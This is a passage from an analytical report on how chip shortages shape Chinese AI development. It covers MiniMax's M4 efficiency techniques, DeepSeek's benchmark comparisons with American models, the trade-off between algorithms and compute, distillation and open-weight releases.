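All these gains are relative to China Telecom's earlier set-up, so they don't show how the 910C compares with an Nvidia chip. The paper also has no section on Xing's benchmark performance. The paper is good evidence that a large state company can train a big model on Huawei chips, but not that the model can compete with the best from DeepSeek or American companies. China Telecom is now training models with about a trillion weights on Ascend chips.

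### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, released its M4 model on 3 December 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax calls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity a "primary constraint" on the compute it could use during development, which fits the evidence that memory also limits Huawei's production.

MiniMax moved most of the key-value cache out of HBM and onto solid-state drives, which are much cheaper and slower. Reading from a drive would normally leave the chip idle, so M4 predicts which parts of the cache it will need two layers ahead and loads them while the chip works on an earlier layer. MiniMax also cut the cache to a quarter of its size in the previous model, and says M4 generates answers with eight times the throughput.

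MiniMax reports that M4 running on Huawei's 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, running on Nvidia's GB300, when each user gets 100 tokens a second. The 950DT has half the memory of the GB300 and 13% of its arithmetic speed. But the comparison is between different models as well as different chips, and M4 might be even faster on the GB300.

The savings also help training, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, is mostly inference. MiniMax spent 20% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. It wants to raise this to 50% because it hasn't yet seen the gains level off, according to a review on Huxiu (有机大橘子, 2026, *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*). As inference makes up more of training, Chinese chips become more useful for training.

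Despite MiniMax's work on efficiency, its founder, Yan Junjie, said at an event on 6 December that a lack of compute was the biggest constraint on M4, and he gave the model 50 points out of 100, according to 정승필. Yan said that extreme efficiency was a precondition for advancing AI and not only a way to save money, according to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax"重生故事* (2026). The company rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure in a year to achieve that efficiency. Yan has an interest in presenting M4 as a triumph over scarcity, but giving his own new product a low mark does not obviously help him promote it.

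### The gap between Chinese and American models

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, gave M4 a 47, tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro for the highest score among models with open weights. 有机大橘子 notes that all 11 models above it were closed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 in November, according to the company's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026).

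In the first half of 2026, DeepSeek compared its scores on reasoning tests with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in *DeepSeek-V4* and estimated that it was about three to six months behind. The estimate applied only to reasoning.

The results for V4.1-Flash show how much the choice of test matters. DeepSeek compared it in September with two American models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all at their highest reasoning settings. These are some of the scores, in percent:

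| Test | V4.1-Flash | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 20.3 | 37.0 | 23.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |

DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash can match leading closed models on the vast majority of benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own table, though, the model beat the American models on only 6 of the 17 tests that list scores for them. It came close on several others.

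Terminal-Bench tests how well models work on a computer's command line. On the older version, six of the seven models in DeepSeek's comparison scored between 87.9% and 90.6%, so it barely distinguishes them any more. On version 4.0, which has harder scientific tasks, Opus 5 led by 20 points. Users may therefore find a large gap in scientific work but none in routine coding. By December, Anthropic had also released stronger models than Opus 5.

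However, V4.1-Flash is a small model by current standards, so these scores understate what Chinese companies could do with more compute. Reaching them with a small model also makes the efficiency gains look more impressive.

### Experiments and users

A released model is the product of one successful training run and a lot of research that outsiders don't see. MiniMax says that reinforcement learning and evaluation alone take up 30% to 40% of its research and development compute. Developers also have to test new designs, many of which fail.

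A larger stock of chips helps most with testing new designs. DeepSeek-V3's training run would take about 12 days on 10,000 H800 chips and 28 hours on 100,000, so a company with the larger stock could try ten designs at full size in the time its rival needed for one. The rival can test ideas on small models first, but some problems appear only at full size. If it chooses the right design to train, its next model may be nearly as good, and benchmark scores would reflect almost none of the difference in research capacity.

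Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a company can serve. Developers usually report scores with the model thinking as long as it can. Raising V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% but took about 2.5 times as many output tokens. A company short of chips can achieve the higher score and still be unable to offer that setting cheaply to millions of users.

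有机大橘子 found M4 cheap for its size but slow, because it reasons for so long that making a web page usually takes at least ten minutes. Many recent models from other companies also reason for a long time, so the delay isn't necessarily caused by a lack of chips. But long reasoning makes the number of chips matter more, since each user needs them for longer.

The loss of rented chips abroad may soon also widen the gap in released models by delaying the next models from companies such as Moonshot.

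### Algorithms or chips

Some people argue that chips matter less than the US government thinks. Their best recent evidence is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that outsiders had usually overestimated their compute. 有机大橘子 cites this as a sign that the chip shortage isn't an absolute barrier for Chinese developers.

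By a rule-of-thumb estimate, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, so DeepSeek's largest run may have been closer in size to Anthropic's than the difference in their chip supplies would suggest. China has enough chips for runs of 10²⁶ operations, but few of its companies have enough good ones in one place. A run of that size would take 100,000 H200s about a month at 40% of peak speed. Meituan's 50,000 accelerators could do it in a little over three months if they were 910Cs and performed 60% as well as H100s. With only 10,000 H200s, about as many as ByteDance had received by the summer of 2026, it would take almost ten months.

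Falling costs also help a country that is short of chips, because it can soon afford abilities that were once very expensive. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But that is the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, and the leading companies keep improving their models.

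Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find better algorithms, so this is consistent with his view of algorithms. Better algorithms can explain most of the improvement from one year to the next while the supply of chips strongly influences who finds them first.

Rivals can also use methods that save compute. China Telecom already uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in Xing, and in its simulations this let the model process long prompts 2.67 times as fast. American companies can read the same papers. If a new method halves the compute that everyone needs, a company with nine times as many chips as a rival keeps its ninefold advantage in computing power.

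If the ratio between two developers' chip supplies stays constant, the weaker one need not fall further behind. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter each year. A developer with a ninth of its rival's chips would then reach that result about 19 months later, whatever the year. DeepSeek estimated a much shorter lag. One reason is that American companies don't put all their extra chips into a single model. Another is that Chinese developers can learn from what others have already done, which costs less than doing it first.

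Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese researchers towards efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls China's research shifted, relative to other work, towards compressing models, making inference more efficient and adapting models with little compute. Their data don't show that the controls caused the shift. American companies want cheaper models too, so much of this work might have happened anyway.

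The evidence so far suggests that the shortage has delayed leading Chinese developers' released models by months and set back their research more. Better algorithms have been a very good substitute for chips, but only a partial one. They would make up for the whole shortage only if Chinese developers kept finding ways to save computing power that their better-supplied rivals couldn't find or copy.

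### Distillation

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of an American one.

A model that solves a hard problem 2% of the time needs 50 attempts, on average, to produce one good solution to learn from. Its developer can instead train it on solutions from a stronger model, which needs only about two attempts if it solves the problem half the time. The stronger model's owner supplies the chips for those attempts, so buying access to an American model is in effect another way of using American chips. The weaker model also learns from every step of a worked solution, whereas a simple reward only indicates whether the final answer was right.

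Distillation has legitimate uses and doesn't necessarily involve copying a competitor's model. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on the judgements of more than 40 teacher models, which its report says came from different stages and branches of the company's own development. The student writes its own answers and the teachers correct them token by token. This combines the teachers' skills in one model that is cheaper to run. The process still takes a lot of compute because the developer has to train the teachers first.

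Training on the outputs of a rival's model, known as distillation, avoids that cost, but the rival can cut off access. One of Reuters' unnamed sources partly blamed a loss of access for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. This is some evidence that Chinese developers had come to depend on distillation, though the source did not say how much. Distillation also works best for catching up, and helps much less in finding abilities that the rival's model lacks.

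Blocking distillation would probably slow Chinese developers without stopping them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a related question, how long it takes others to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. They can develop one themselves, distil a hosted model or use a comparable foreign release, among other routes. In the simplest version, the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of success over time. If three routes would each take three years on average, the first success would come after one year on average. Closing one route would raise that to 18 months. Real routes are not independent, since developers who can't distil may put more effort into their own research.

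### Open weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. MiniMax planned to publish M4's weights a few weeks after launch, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). The delay would give MiniMax's own paid service a short head start.

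Releasing models openly is partly a sensible response to a shortage of chips. A developer without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let other companies run its model on their own chips, including in countries where Nvidia's best chips are freely available. The developer gives up some revenue but gains users and a reputation. Outside engineers also improve the software for free. Jin and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, can serve two to four times as many requests at a similar speed.

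The largest models limit this benefit. Even if M4's weights were compressed to four bits each, they would take up almost 1.4 terabytes, requiring at least ten H200s just to hold them in memory. Cloud companies can manage that, but most universities and small firms can't. Smaller models such as Xing's open version, which has 29 billion weights, are much easier to run.

It is less clear that the US controls caused Chinese developers to choose openness. Both governments had supported open-source AI before the controls, and China's had encouraged open innovation since at least 2015. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around major US policy events. Copies rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference is consistent with their argument that controls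 make open models more valuable, but the increase for Chinese projects was only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. Other events at the time, such as the release of a popular model, could also have affected the result.

Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. A free model helps a little-known start-up attract developers, and once several rivals have released theirs, a company will struggle to charge much for a closed model of similar quality.

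Releasing model weights openly also suits Beijing's policy of self-reliance, because nobody can withdraw weights that Chinese companies have already downloaded. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026, Xi Jinping called for more open-source development. But open release could conflict with using American chips, because the January 2026 rule on the H200 restricts what cloud companies may do with weights trained on that chip.
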